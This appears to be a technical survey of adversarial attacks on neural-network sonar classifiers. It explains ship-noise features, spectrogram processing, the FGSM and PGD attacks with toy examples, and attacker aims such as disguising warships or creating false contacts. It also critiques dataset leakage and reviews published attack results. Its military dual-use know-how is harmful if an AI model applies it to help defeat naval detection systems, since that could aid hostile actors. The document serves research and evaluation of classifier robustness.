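# Adversarial attacks on sonar and underwater acoustic target recognition

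## How sonar classifiers work and how they can be fooled

Underwater acoustic target recognition means identifying a ship, submarine or submerged object from the noise it makes or the echo it returns. Sonar operators have long done this with displays and hand-designed measurements. Over the past decade, researchers have increasingly used neural networks, which learn the task from labelled recordings. As with networks that classify photographs, it is often possible to compute a very small change to the input that makes the output wrong. An adversarial attack deliberately exploits this weakness.

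An attacker can fairly easily make an adversarial change to a recording in a computer file. At sea, the attacker can usually only emit sound, which the water alters before it reaches a sensor. Most of the uncertainty about these attacks is about whether changes that work in a file also work at sea.

### Passive and active sonar

Passive sonar only listens. Active sonar transmits a pulse and analyses the echo, whose delay gives the distance to an object and whose strength gives some idea of what the object is. Aubard, Madureira and colleagues (2024), in *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics*, describe the trade-off that governs the choice of frequency: low frequencies travel far but carry little detail, while high frequencies give a sharp picture at short range. (Synthetic aperture sonar, a newer type, gets around part of this.)

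Many active sonars produce images. A side-scan sonar images the seabed to the left and right of a moving vehicle, and a forward-looking sonar shows what lies ahead. A network can process these images much as it would photographs. *Histogram-Based Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Passive and Active Sonar Classification* (Mohammadi, Carreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses test images of bottles, cans, tyres and valves that are only 96 pixels square. Passive sonar gives no image of the object, so a program has to turn the sound into a picture.

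### What a ship sounds like

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Evidence*, model ship-radiated noise as a weighted sum of three parts:

s(t) = w₁ · s_tonal(t) + w₂ · s_continuous(t) + w₃ · s_modulated(t)

The tonal part consists of steady tones. A propeller shaft that turns f times a second produces tones at f hertz and its multiples. A propeller with Z blades adds tones at Z × f, called the blade rate, and its multiples. Onboard machinery adds tones at its own frequencies. The continuous part is a broad hiss. The modulated part is also a hiss, but it swells and fades at the blade rate as each blade passes.

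Much of the hiss comes from cavitation, in which vapour bubbles form on the propeller and suddenly collapse. According to *Unsteady cavitation dynamics and frequency lock-in of a freely vibrating hydrofoil* (2022), propeller noise dominates every other source on the ship once cavitation begins, and regular changes in the volume of the bubbles add tones. But *A Methodology for Characterizing Underwater Radiated Noise from Submerged Electric Vehicles* (2026) calculated that cavitation was unlikely for a submerged vehicle with a 40-centimetre propeller, even at its top test speed of 2.9 metres a second. Its signature was therefore propulsion and motor-drive noise. A classifier trained mostly on cavitating merchant ships would detect little of what it relies on in a vessel like that.

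Zhang and colleagues use their formula to generate artificial ships, and their settings show how close the classes can lie.

| Simulated vessel | Propeller blades | Shaft rate (Hz) | Machinery lines (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo ship | 3–5 | 1.3–2.5 | 60–80 and 145–175 |
| Passenger ship | 3–5 | 1.6–2.75 | 90–110 and 175–205 |
| Fishing vessel | 3–5 | 2–3.2 | 55–75 and 115–145 |
| Motorboat | 5–6 | 1.4–2.4 | 105–125 and 220–250 |

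If a cargo ship and a fishing vessel both have four-bladed propellers turning twice a second, they have the same blade rate, 8 Hz. Their lower machinery lines overlap too, so in this simulated fleet the two differ mainly in their upper machinery line.

Sonar analysts traditionally use two displays to find such cues. LOFAR (low-frequency analysis and recording) shows tones as thin lines that persist over time. DEMON (detection of envelope modulation on noise) measures how often the hiss gets louder and quieter, which reveals the shaft and blade rates. *Underwater Acoustic Signal Recognition Based on Salient Feature* (2023) treats those two rates as the main evidence of vessel type in a DEMON spectrum.

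### From five seconds of sound to a list of probabilities

Detection comes before recognition and decides whether anything is there. Detectors have typically measured energy or, where a template of the signal exists, matched the recording against it. Recognition works on the contacts that detection passes on. For example, its input might be a five-second clip from a hydrophone recording of a cargo ship with a four-bladed propeller.

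Mohammadi and colleagues resample their recordings to 16,000 values a second, so the five seconds become a row of 80,000 numbers called the waveform. A short-time Fourier transform then divides the waveform into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds, each starting 32 milliseconds after the previous one. The transform gives the strength of each frequency in each window. Placed side by side, these results form a spectrogram of roughly 150 columns, with time running left to right and frequency bottom to top.

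Next, a bank of triangular filters merges neighbouring frequencies into 128 bands that widen with frequency. The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates human hearing. The scale has no special connection with ships, but it gives finer detail at low frequencies, where the machinery lines lie. The logarithm of the result is the log-mel-spectrogram, a grid of nearly 20,000 numbers. Some systems then apply a discrete cosine transform to each column, which summarises its overall shape in mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs).

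A window of 2,048 samples cannot separate frequencies less than about 7.8 Hz apart, so the 2 Hz shaft tone and the 8 Hz blade tone both end up in the lowest few rows. Each column also spans about one full blade period, which blurs the rhythm of the hiss. The usual picture therefore obscures the cues that DEMON brings out. To address this, Zhang and colleagues give the classifier three pictures at once: a mel-spectrogram, a spectrogram with long windows for the tones, and a DEMON spectrogram. *Modulation Feature Enhancement with a Multi-Stage Attention Network* (2026) uses DEMON features directly. An attack designed for one kind of picture may not work on a classifier that uses another.

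The network takes the grid and returns a probability for each class, such as 0.81 for cargo ship, 0.12 for tanker and the remaining 0.07 split among the other classes. The class with the highest probability is the answer. Most classifiers use one of two families of network, and *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (2023) describes both using a grid of 512 time steps by 128 mel bands.

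A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the spectrogram. Each kernel responds to one local pattern, such as a short stretch of horizontal line, wherever it occurs. Pooling layers then reduce each small area to its average or maximum, and the next layer of kernels works on the smaller result. After several rounds, a final layer turns the patterns into a score for each class.

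A transformer cuts the spectrogram into patches and turns each into a list of numbers. It also encodes each patch's position, because a line at 70 Hz means something different from the same line at 160 Hz. An operation called attention then calculates, for every pair of patches, how much one should contribute to the updated description of the other. This lets the transformer directly combine a tone in the first second with a tone in the fifth, or with a band of hiss at a much higher frequency. In the 2023 study, heatmaps of the spectrogram regions that most influenced the output confirmed the difference between local and global patterns. They also showed that DenseNet, one of the convolutional networks, relied on features of the background noise, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network has learned to recognize the ship itself.

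Zhang and colleagues connect their acoustic network to a language model, which outputs the evidence (shaft rate, blade rate, machinery lines) before identifying the vessel. So far they have tested it on simulated recordings of four vessel types. General-purpose audio-language models are of little use here without such adaptation. In a benchmark that they cite, the best of nine scored 13.1 per cent on fine-grained underwater classes, compared with 7.7 per cent for guessing.

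### Computing a perturbation

During training, a program uses a loss, L, to measure how wrong the network is. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. A probability of 0.81 gives a loss of 0.21, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. The program calculates how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

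An attacker turns this around. The weights stay fixed. The attacker calculates how the loss responds to each number in the *input* and shifts the input so that the loss rises. If x is the spectrogram, y its true class, f the network and d the change, the attacker looks for the d that solves

maximise L(f(x + d), y), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every number i in the input

That d is an adversarial perturbation. The bound ε keeps it small. Without the bound, anyone could defeat a classifier by replacing the recording with a different one. ε has the same units as the input. For a normalised log-mel-spectrogram, these are not decibels of sound in the water, so a small change to the spectrogram may not correspond to a quiet sound.

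The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves the problem roughly, in one step:

d = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓL states, for each input number, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every number by the full ε in the harmful direction. (The 2023 study at one point describes FGSM as adjusting the model's weights, but its formula changes only the input.)

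Suppose a toy classifier takes the levels in two frequency bands, x₁ and x₂, and computes the score 3x₁ − 2x₂. It answers "cargo ship" if the score is positive and "fishing vessel" if it is negative. For the input (0.60, 0.70), the score is 1.8 − 1.4 = 0.4, so the classifier correctly answers "cargo ship". To raise the loss, the attacker must lower the score, which means lowering x₁ and raising x₂. Changing each level by ε = 0.1 gives the input (0.50, 0.80) and a score of 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1, so the classifier now answers "fishing vessel".

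The score fell by 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5, which is the bound multiplied by the sum of the weights' absolute values. This example spectrogram has two numbers, but a real one has tens of thousands. If every number changes slightly in the direction that lowers the score, the total drop can still be large. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because most of its effects cancel out.

Real networks are curved, though, so a direction that is harmful at the starting point may stop being harmful a little further on. If the toy score is changed to 100(x₁ − 0.57)² − 2x₂ + 1.55, its value at (0.60, 0.70) is 0.24, which is still cargo ship. The gradient has the same signs as before, so FGSM moves to (0.50, 0.80) again, but this step overshoots and raises the score to 0.44, making the classifier more confident in the right answer.

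Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₖ), y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any number more than ε from its original value back to the limit. With α = 0.03, the first step reaches (0.57, 0.73). The first number is now at the bottom of the curve, where its gradient is zero, so it stops changing. The second number rises to 0.76 on the second step and 0.79 on the third, when the score turns negative, at −0.03. A fourth step would take it to 0.82, outside the bound, so the projection returns it to 0.80. The attack ends at (0.57, 0.80) with a score of −0.05, and the classifier outputs "fishing vessel". FGSM failed with the same ε.

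PGD often begins from a random point inside the permitted range to avoid getting stuck near the start. It takes more computation because every step needs a new gradient, but it generally did more damage in the 2023 study's ship-noise experiments. Attacks on photographs usually include a second limit that keeps every pixel at a valid brightness. The 2023 study omits this limit because spectral power has no such fixed range.

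### What an attacker may want, and what an attacker can reach

The formula above describes an untargeted attack, for which any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the answer, and so lowers the loss for the chosen class instead of raising it for the true one. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (2019) makes the same distinction for everyday sounds. In sonar the practical aims come down to these:

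- Hiding a vessel, so that the classifier labels it as background noise.
- Changing its class, so that a warship, for instance, passes for a trawler.
- Creating a false contact, where empty water yields a "submarine" or a rock on the seabed a "mine".

Hiding a ship is harder than disguising it as another type, because detection comes before recognition and an energy detector doesn't depend on the classifier's output. A perturbation that changes the label from "cargo ship" to "background" leaves the ship's energy in the water, and an attacker who emits extra sound will usually add to it. To disguise the ship, the attacker only needs the contact to be mislabeled, so it may remain on the display. A false contact can be useful even if it fails close inspection, because checking it takes up an aircraft's or a ship's time.

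Attackers also differ in what they know. The toy example was a white-box attack because the attacker had the formula and could differentiate it. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot access the model's internal parameters. The 2019 study divides black-box attacks into a limited case, where the attacker knows the network's design and outputs, and a zero-knowledge case, where the attacker knows neither. Black-box attackers commonly train a surrogate model, compute the perturbation on it, and hope that the perturbation also fools the target. How often this works in sonar has to be measured by experiment.

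Attacks also differ in what the attacker can alter. An attacker with logical access edits the classifier's input directly, as in the toy example and the 2023 study, which edits spectrograms. Someone with that much access to a navy's sonar computer would have simpler ways to cause trouble, so such results are better read as a test of how fragile the network is than as a description of a threat at sea.

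Physical access means influencing only what the sensor receives. In the simplest case an interferer, a sound source separate from the target, emits an attack signal a(t). If s(t) is the ship's noise and n(t) the background, the hydrophone receives

y(t) = h₁ ∗ s(t) + h₂ ∗ a(t) + n(t)

where h₁ and h₂ stand for what the water does to each sound along its path, and ∗ means that the path smears the sound into a set of delayed and weakened copies. The attacker chooses a(t) and nothing else. The perturbation is whatever change that sound causes in the spectrogram after the journey, so the freedom to set each number separately is gone. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (2024) studies an arrangement of this kind, with image-recognition networks as the detector's classifiers and with the propagation of the sound computed, not tried in water.

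White-box attacks with logical access are the easiest to mount and study. A navy would worry most about a black-box attack through the water.

### Who uses sonar classifiers today

These weaknesses matter outside the laboratory only to the extent that people rely on such networks. Navies have long had automatic aids. The US Navy's *AN/SQQ-89(V) Undersea Warfare / Anti-Submarine Warfare Combat System* (2021) describes a shipboard system that combines active and passive sonar to detect, locate and classify targets, but classification need not involve a neural network. A 2026 US Navy research call suggests that older methods are still widely used. It says the tracking algorithms in the Navy's operational passive sonars are typically Kalman filters and similar statistical tools, which often fail to make full use of machine learning.

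The best-documented newer work comes from AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In late 2023 Dstl, the British defence laboratory, announced that its algorithms had processed data on US maritime patrol aircraft for the first time. During an exercise in July 2025, jointly developed algorithms ran live on an Australian P-8A, which hunts submarines by dropping floating hydrophones called sonobuoys into the sea. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*, the algorithms are meant to locate and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone. The crew stayed in charge during the exercise. "AI is a helper, not a decider," Wing Commander Kate Conroy said in the department's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025). Britain has not yet put the algorithms on its own P-8s. In *Boeing P-8*, a written answer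 to parliament, the defence minister Pollard (2026) spoke only of plans to fly them in future.

The American company Lockheed Martin has publicly shown the most progress with a single product. Peck (2026) reports in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* that, at the RIMPAC exercise near Hawaii in July 2026, Navy helicopters dropped sonobuoys that fed data to SensorMAX, a system that helped crews identify targets. When a new sound turned up, operators on the ground labelled it, retrained the model and radioed the update to the helicopter. Lockheed Martin calls the demonstration a success and estimates that each retraining cycle takes under five minutes. According to Janes, Navy officials were not discussing immediate plans for new anti-submarine technology.

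Fast retraining can both hinder and help an attacker. A perturbation computed against earlier weights may fail against the retrained model, but if the model learns from sounds recorded at sea, an opponent can choose some of the sounds it learns from.

Seabed search looks closer to routine use. The US Navy has machine-learning models on uncrewed underwater vehicles to detect targets, and Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reported that an exercise in autumn 2023 cut the time for a model update from six months to a few days. NATO's maritime research centre is still collecting data to support automatic recognition of naval mines with new sonars, as it did in a 2025 sea trial described in NATO CMRE's *Autonomous Naval Mine Warfare*. The UK Ministry of Defence has promised to buy more sensors, drones and "AI systems" for use against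 submarines in the North Atlantic, but its *£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables* (2026) does not specify what the AI will do.

None of these announcements gives a network's design, inputs or error rate, so outsiders can't tell how closely the systems on aircraft and vehicles resemble the ones that researchers attack. Research prototypes are far more open. *Cognitive Passive Sonar Classification Using Integrated Multi-Convolutional Neural Networks and Data Fusion* (Hunter, 2025), from the US Naval Postgraduate School, combines three convolutional networks into one passive sonar classifier. Mohammadi and colleagues, two of them at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, had US defence funding and published their code. For passive sonar, they trained and tested on ShipsEar, DeepShip and VTUAD, which are vessel-noise datasets that other researchers can also use.

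## The public recordings and what scores on them mean

Researchers who attack ship-noise classifiers mostly use the same few public datasets, mainly ShipsEar and DeepShip. These datasets are small, and nearly all the ships in them are civilian. Many published accuracy figures are probably too high, because clips of the same ships, often from the same recordings, appear in both the training and test data. Researchers usually measure an attack by how far it lowers accuracy, so an error in the starting figure affects the measured drop.

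### Recordings of ships

A team at the University of Vigo recorded ShipsEar on the Atlantic coast of north-west Spain in 2012 and 2013. The dataset has 90 recordings of 11 vessel types and natural background noise, each 15 seconds to 10 minutes long. *A survey on machine learning in ship radiated noise* (Hummel, van der Mei and Bhulai, 2024) gives a total length of 3 hours and 8 minutes and a sampling rate of 22,050 Hz, but *Modulation Feature Enhancement with a Multi-Stage Attention Network* gives the rate as 52,734 Hz. Audio sampled at the lower rate contains nothing above about 11 kHz.

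ShipsEar has good metadata by the standards of the field, including position, sea depth, wind speed and approximate distance to the ship. In *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024) counted 65 ShipsEar recordings made less than 50 metres from the ship and only one made more than 200 metres away. The water was never deeper than 20 metres. A navy would usually want to identify a ship from a much greater distance. (The "adversarial" in the paper's title refers to a training technique, not an attack.)

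*DeepShip* (Irfan, Jiangbin and colleagues, 2021) uses 47 hours of sound from the archive of Ocean Networks Canada (ONC), an observatory whose hydrophones record continuously off British Columbia. The labels come from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, type and position by radio. The dataset covers 265 ships in four classes, all recorded within 2 kilometres of a hydrophone in the Strait of Georgia. The hydrophones there lie about 100 metres down and take 32,000 samples a second.

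Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *UniqueShip*, counted the individual ships under each DeepShip label and found 133 tankers, 69 cargo ships, 46 passenger ships and only 17 tugs. Tugs fill 11 of the dataset's 47 hours, but a network trained on DeepShip learns about tugs from only those 17 boats.

Other groups have since used the same archive. VTUAD covers June to November 2017 and comes in three versions, with ships up to 2, 3 or 4 kilometres away. The 4-kilometre version contains five tankers. Oceanship covers July 2020 to February 2021, and UniqueShip draws on recordings from 2016 to 2023.

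| Dataset | Place | Hours of audio | Ships | Classes | Distance to ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShipsEar | Vigo, Spain | 3 | 90 recordings | 12 | Mostly under 50 m |
| DeepShip | Strait of Georgia, Canada | 47 | 265 | 4 | Up to 2 km |
| VTUAD | Strait of Georgia, Canada | 49 | About 100 in each version | 5 | Up to 2, 3 or 4 km |
| Oceanship | Strait of Georgia, Canada | 121 | 892 | 15 | Up to 1.5 km |
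| QiandaoEar22 | Qiandao Lake, China | 31 | 20 labelled targets | 20 | Near, medium or far |
| UniqueShip | Strait of Georgia, Canada | 3,437 | 4,218 | 12 | Up to 2 km |

Du and Hong (2024) recorded *QiandaoEar22* with a hydrophone 10 to 15 metres down in a Chinese lake, over five days in the June 2022 tourist season. Most of the boats were sightseeing boats and speedboats. About 22 of the 31 hours are background. Many clips contain several boats at once, which is closer to a real harbour than DeepShip's single-ship recordings.

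The largest collection so far is *ONCship* (Cao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), with 4,521 hours from six ONC stations and 22 vessel types. It appeared in October 2026 and UniqueShip in September, so earlier attack studies could not use either. *ONCship* also describes IARA, which has 130 hours and 34 vessel types from the Santos Basin off Brazil and is useful mainly because it was recorded outside Canada. For small boats, *A Database of Underwater Radiated Noise from Small Vessels* (Shipton, Obradović and colleagues) has measurements of 1,148 passages through a canal in Croatia. It gives source levels, which anyone planning an attack at sea would need to work out how loud an interferer must be.

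These recordings are fairly easy to get. The Vigo team gives out ShipsEar samples freely and the full database on request. VTUAD and QiandaoEar22 are on the IEEE DataPort archive, and UniqueShip has its own website with ready-made training and test sets.

### Why warships are missing

Du and Hong write that military secrecy keeps most recordings from naval facilities out of reach and that experiments in water are expensive. The way researchers now build datasets is another obstacle. ONC labels depend on AIS, so vessels that don't broadcast get no label, including submerged submarines, which can't broadcast.

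ONCship has a "Military" label with 3,834 ten-second clips, which total under 11 hours, or about 0.3 per cent of the labelled single-ship audio. The label covers only vessels that were identifying themselves by radio when recorded, and it doesn't by itself distinguish a frigate from a supply ship. QiandaoEar22 includes an uncrewed underwater vehicle, but the experiments used only about 45 minutes of its recordings.

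Public data therefore support claims about merchant ships, ferries and tugs near the coast. Any claim about submarines is an extrapolation to vessels that are quieter and often don't cavitate. An attacker who trains a surrogate model on public data has the same problem.

### Public data for active sonar

The best-known active-sonar dataset, the "mines and rocks" set in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, is also one of the smallest. It has 208 echoes, 111 from a metal cylinder that stands in for a mine and 97 from rocks. Each echo is represented by 60 numbers, which give the energy in successive frequency bands. An attacker can therefore change at most 60 values per echo, compared with nearly 20,000 in a typical ship-noise spectrogram.

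The other common sets contain images. SeabedObjects-KLSG has side-scan images of wrecks, aircraft and other objects on the seabed, and SWDD has side-scan images of harbour walls. UATD has forward-looking sonar images of objects that its makers placed in lakes and shallow sea water. A more recent set has images of unexploded ordnance taken under controlled conditions.

Aubard and colleagues declined to rank published sonar-image networks because their developers had tested them on different, mostly private data from different sonars. They also warn that images from different makes of sonar differ enough to cause a network to make errors.

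### How leakage inflates a score

A network needs many inputs of the same length, so researchers cut each recording into clips of a few seconds. If they then shuffle the clips and set some aside for testing, clips from the same recording end up in both the training and test sets, which is called data leakage. Ship noise is especially prone to this because the noise of a ship at steady speed is repetitive. Xie, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Advancing Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition via Adaptive Data Pruning and Smoothness-Inducing Regularization*, show 30-second segments of one recording whose spectrograms are nearly identical. When they removed near-duplicates from the ShipsEar training data, accuracy rose from 77.1 to 80.4 per cent and training took less than half the time.

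ShipsEar, for example, has five recordings of dredgers, which yield 52 five-second clips. If we round this to 50 clips, ten from each recording, and set ten aside at random for testing, each test clip has nine others from the same recording. On average, 9 × 40/49, or about seven, of those nine are in the training data. The chance that a given test clip has none in the training data is about one in two billion.

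A program that has learned nothing about dredgers and simply copies the label of the most similar training clip may get all ten test clips right. For each one, it will nearly always find a training clip from the same recording, with the same ship, hydrophone, wind and background. If the researcher instead holds back one whole recording, the program may get all ten of its clips wrong, because no clips from that recording are in the training set.

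The second test is fairer but noisier. Its ten clips come from one dredger on one day, so they amount to little more than a single observation. Holding back a different recording could change the result completely.

Hashemi and colleagues measured the effect on three datasets. They trained networks on random splits and on splits that confined each ship to either the training or the test data, repeating each experiment on five splits. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the spread across the five splits. Swin and ViT are transformers, and MobileNet is a convolutional network.

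| Dataset and network | Random split | Ships kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| DeepShip, Swin | 71.0 ± 2.9 | 58.8 ± 7.7 |
| VTUAD (4 km), Swin | 88.8 ± 0.3 | 41.6 ± 6.9 |
| UniqueShip, Swin | 82.6 ± 0.4 | 66.5 ± 1.2 |
| UniqueShip, ViT | 83.7 ± 0.4 | 65.0 ± 2.7 |
| UniqueShip, MobileNet | 72.8 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 1.2 |

The score on VTUAD falls by 47 points, partly because the dataset has so few ships. It has only five tankers, so if the training, validation and test sets must each contain a different one, at most three are left for training. The same network scored 89.3 per cent on the split published with VTUAD, so anyone who uses that split unchanged gets an inflated score.

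In the DeepShip row, the random split shuffled whole audio files, so no file was in both the training and test sets. Accuracy still fell by 12 points when the split also kept each ship in only one set. DeepShip has 609 recordings of 265 ships, so the same ship often turns up in more than one file. ShipsEar has repeats too, including several recordings of a ferry called Minho Uno. Splitting by recording removes the worst of the leakage, but the network can still benefit from training on other recordings of the same ship.

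Leakage can also change which network looks best. On UniqueShip, ViT leads with a random split and Swin leads without leakage, although both gaps are small.

In *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) report that their small network scored 99.1 per cent on a ready-made ShipsEar split. The score made them suspicious, and they couldn't trace the clips back to the original recordings. An earlier group that separated training and test data by recording got 64 to 70 per cent, though with different networks and processing. Soti and colleagues then tried to reproduce a published DeepShip accuracy of 95.1 per cent. They recovered the same 609 recordings and 56,468 segments, but their network scored 99.5 per cent on its training data and only 62.1 per cent on held-out recordings. The original publication leaves out several details, so leakage is only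 one possible explanation for the gap between its result and theirs.

*Unraveling Complex Data Diversity in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2024) reports that almost no earlier study had disclosed how it split its data, and lists the file numbers in its own split. When no ship appeared in both the training and test data, Cao and colleagues got at most 69 per cent on DeepShip and 76 per cent on ShipsEar, using large networks with thousands of hours of pre-training. A DeepShip score in the high nineties is doubtful until its authors show how they split the data.

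Networks can also learn a shortcut from background noise. The commonly used version of DeepShip has no background class, so researchers who want one often take recordings from another source. Elsborg, Vegge and Bhowmik (2025), in *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks*, point out that a network can then tell the two sources apart by their hydrophones and noise floors without detecting a ship. To make such a network classify a ship as background, an attack may only have to imitate a different hydrophone.

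Recognising an individual vessel is the one task for which the same ship must appear in both the training and test sets, but the clips in each should still come from different encounters. Du and Hong report accuracies of up to 99.6 per cent for picking out particular targets, using three-second clips from a single five-day campaign. Cao and colleagues used 50 ships and drew their one-minute samples from voyages at least six hours apart. Their network identified the correct ship 53 per cent of the time. Their task is harder because there are 50 possible answers, but it is also much closer to what "recognising a ship" normally means.

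### What range, weather and place do without an attacker

Even when the recordings are split fairly, the network is trained and tested on the same stretch of water with the same kind of hydrophone. Accuracy often falls further when these change.

Distance is the easiest change to study, because VTUAD was built for it. In the original benchmark, scores were between 93 and 95 per cent when all the ships were in one distance band, and 84 per cent when the three bands were mixed. Much of the error came from background noise. The network labelled 14 per cent of the background clips as tugs, producing false contacts without an attack.

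Water absorbs high frequencies more strongly than low ones, so the upper part of a ship's signature fades first with distance. Elsborg and colleagues trained a network that learns its own 96 frequency filters. Roughly the lowest 60 helped to separate tugs from background when ships were within 2 kilometres, but only about the lowest ten did in the 4-kilometre version. Their network raised the mixed-distance score to 96.6 per cent. But VTUAD's published split appears to assign one-second clips at random, so this figure is probably better evidence of how the network handles new distances than of how it handles new ships.

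Within 2 kilometres, distance seems to have little effect on how well a classifier identifies ships. Hashemi and colleagues trained a second program to predict, from a clip's metadata alone, whether their ship classifier would get that clip right. Always guessing "right" was correct 61.7 per cent of the time. Knowing the distance raised accuracy only to 61.8 per cent, but knowing the ship's identity raised it to about 77 per cent, because some ships are easier to classify than others.

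Xie, Xu and colleagues compare recordings of Minho Uno made under different conditions. Winds of 10.5 and 13 kilometres an hour add vertical stripes to the spectrogram, and greater distance and depth weaken its upper part. An attacker might make similar changes on purpose.

Hummel, Gansekoele and colleagues (2025), in *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition*, trained networks on DeepShip recordings up to November 2017 and tested them on later ones. A conventionally trained network scored 54 per cent. Almost 60 per cent of the test samples came from ships that weren't in the training data, so the score doesn't separate the effect of new ships from that of a new season. When they used the same network's features to classify ShipsEar recordings into five classes, it scored 21 per cent, about the same as guessing. A different training algorithm raised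 that to 44 per cent, so the original training method caused some of the failure.

*From Human Speech to Ocean Signals* (2026) also tested networks on Spanish recordings (ShipsEar) after training them on Canadian ones (DeepShip). Conventional networks did very badly on ShipsEar's passenger ships, while a network adapted from a large speech model did much better. The test covered only one class of ship, so the result is encouraging but limited.

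The ability to recognise individual ships is even harder to transfer. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026) tested whether a network trained on another group of hydrophones could match repeat passages of ships in ONC recordings. For ships it had not been trained on, the results were no better than chance, even after further training on other ONC ships. A traditional method based on tones did no better. The test had only 17 queries from seven ships, so a modest ability could have gone unnoticed.

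### What an attack experiment needs

An attack study should keep each recording entirely in either the training set or the test set, and do the same for each ship wherever its identity is known. Suppose a network scores 90 per cent with leakage and 60 per cent without, and an attack lowers either score to 20. The study would report a loss of 70 points with leakage and 40 without, for what may be the same attack. Leakage can also make a universal perturbation look more effective than it is. If the attacker computes it on clips that are nearly identical to the test clips, its success on the test clips is no evidence that it works on other ships.

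It also helps to measure the size of a dataset in ships rather than clips. A thousand clips from ten ships are closer to ten observations than to a thousand, and because some ships are much easier to classify than others, two or three of them can largely determine the average score.

The study then needs a control with random noise of equal strength. Ship classifiers already stumble over wind and distance, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show that the attacker's calculation achieved anything. For a simple linear classifier, the expected difference is easy to work out. Let the input have N numbers, each with a weight of size w, and let the attack change every number by ε in the harmful direction. The two kinds of change then move the score by

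computed perturbation: N · w · ε

random signs, typical size: √N · w · ε

In a linear model, a computed change is √N times as effective as random noise of the same size, where N is the number of input values. For a spectrogram of 20,000 numbers, that is a factor of about 141. Real networks aren't linear, so the factor has to be measured. If accuracy is 65 per cent on clean clips, 50 with random noise and 20 under attack, then noise alone accounts for 15 of the 45 points lost.

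The attack and the noise it is compared with have to be equally strong by the same measure. When the attacker edits a spectrogram, the noise should obey the same limit ε as the edit. When the attacker plays a sound into the water, the noise should have the same source level and cover the same frequencies as that sound. Otherwise the attack may work only because a loud sound drowns out the ship, which is ordinary jamming and needs no knowledge of the network.

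The last requirement is a test on a second dataset recorded in different waters. VTUAD is a poor partner for DeepShip because it was recorded at the same site, entirely within DeepShip's recording period. ShipsEar or IARA would be better, but ShipsEar shares only two classes with DeepShip, passenger ships and tugs, and has only about three minutes of tug recordings. The experimenter should also measure the network's accuracy on the second dataset before any attack, because if it is already close to chance, there is almost no real performance for an attack to degrade.

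## Changing the spectrogram of ship noise

The most complete published attack on ship-noise classifiers appeared in 2023, in *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models*. Feng and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, made small changes to spectrograms from the ShipsEar dataset and cut the accuracy of four networks from over 90 per cent to between 0 and 19 per cent. They never turned the edited spectrograms back into sound, so the study does not show whether any sound could have the same effect.

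### Four networks and two datasets

ResNet18 and DenseNet169 are convolutional networks, while STM (the Spectrogram Transformer Model) and UATRT are transformers. STM has the standard design. UATRT, which two members of the team had introduced a year earlier, cuts the spectrogram into patches in stages to capture more local detail. The team trained each network five times and attacked only the most accurate copy, so another training run might have changed the ranking.

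They cut the recordings into five-second clips and turned each clip into a grid of 512 time steps by 128 mel bands, or 65,536 numbers. ShipsEar supplied 1,007 training clips and 433 test clips in five classes, four for vessels grouped by size and one for background noise. DeepShip supplied 7,000 training clips and 3,000 test clips, about 14 of its 47 hours of recordings, in its usual four classes. They ran the whole study on one computer with a consumer graphics card.

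The team split the data by clip rather than by recording, so leakage has probably inflated the clean scores, which were over 90 per cent on ShipsEar and about 78 per cent or more on DeepShip.

Both attacks, FGSM and PGD, were white-box and untargeted. The study states their strength as a step size, α. For FGSM, α is also the limit on how much each number can change. PGD has a separate limit, but the study gives neither that limit nor the number of steps, so nobody can repeat the PGD attack exactly.

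### Accuracy under attack

The table shows accuracy on ShipsEar in per cent, with FGSM before the slash and PGD after it.

| Step size α | ResNet | DenseNet | STM | UATRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 84.5 / 83.8 | 67.9 / 53.1 | 31.6 / 23.3 | 15.9 / 8.1 |
| 0.02 | 62.4 / 53.6 | 36.3 / 12.0 | 24.9 / 21.2 | 0.5 / 0 |
| 0.03 | 38.3 / 25.4 | 20.3 / 5.1 | 22.4 / 19.9 | 0 / 0 |
| 0.04 | 24.7 / 12.2 | 12.7 / 3.5 | 22.4 / 19.9 | 0 / 0 |
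| 0.05 | 18.0 / 8.8 | 9.0 / 3.0 | 20.8 / 17.8 | 0 / 0 |
| 0.06 | 13.2 / 6.9 | 5.5 / 2.8 | 20.1 / 18.7 | 0 / 0 |

UATRT was the most accurate network on clean clips and the easiest to fool. PGD reduced accuracy at least as much as FGSM in every test, although the difference was sometimes tiny, such as three clips out of 433 for ResNet at α = 0.01. On DeepShip, PGD lowered the accuracy of ResNet, DenseNet and UATRT to almost zero.

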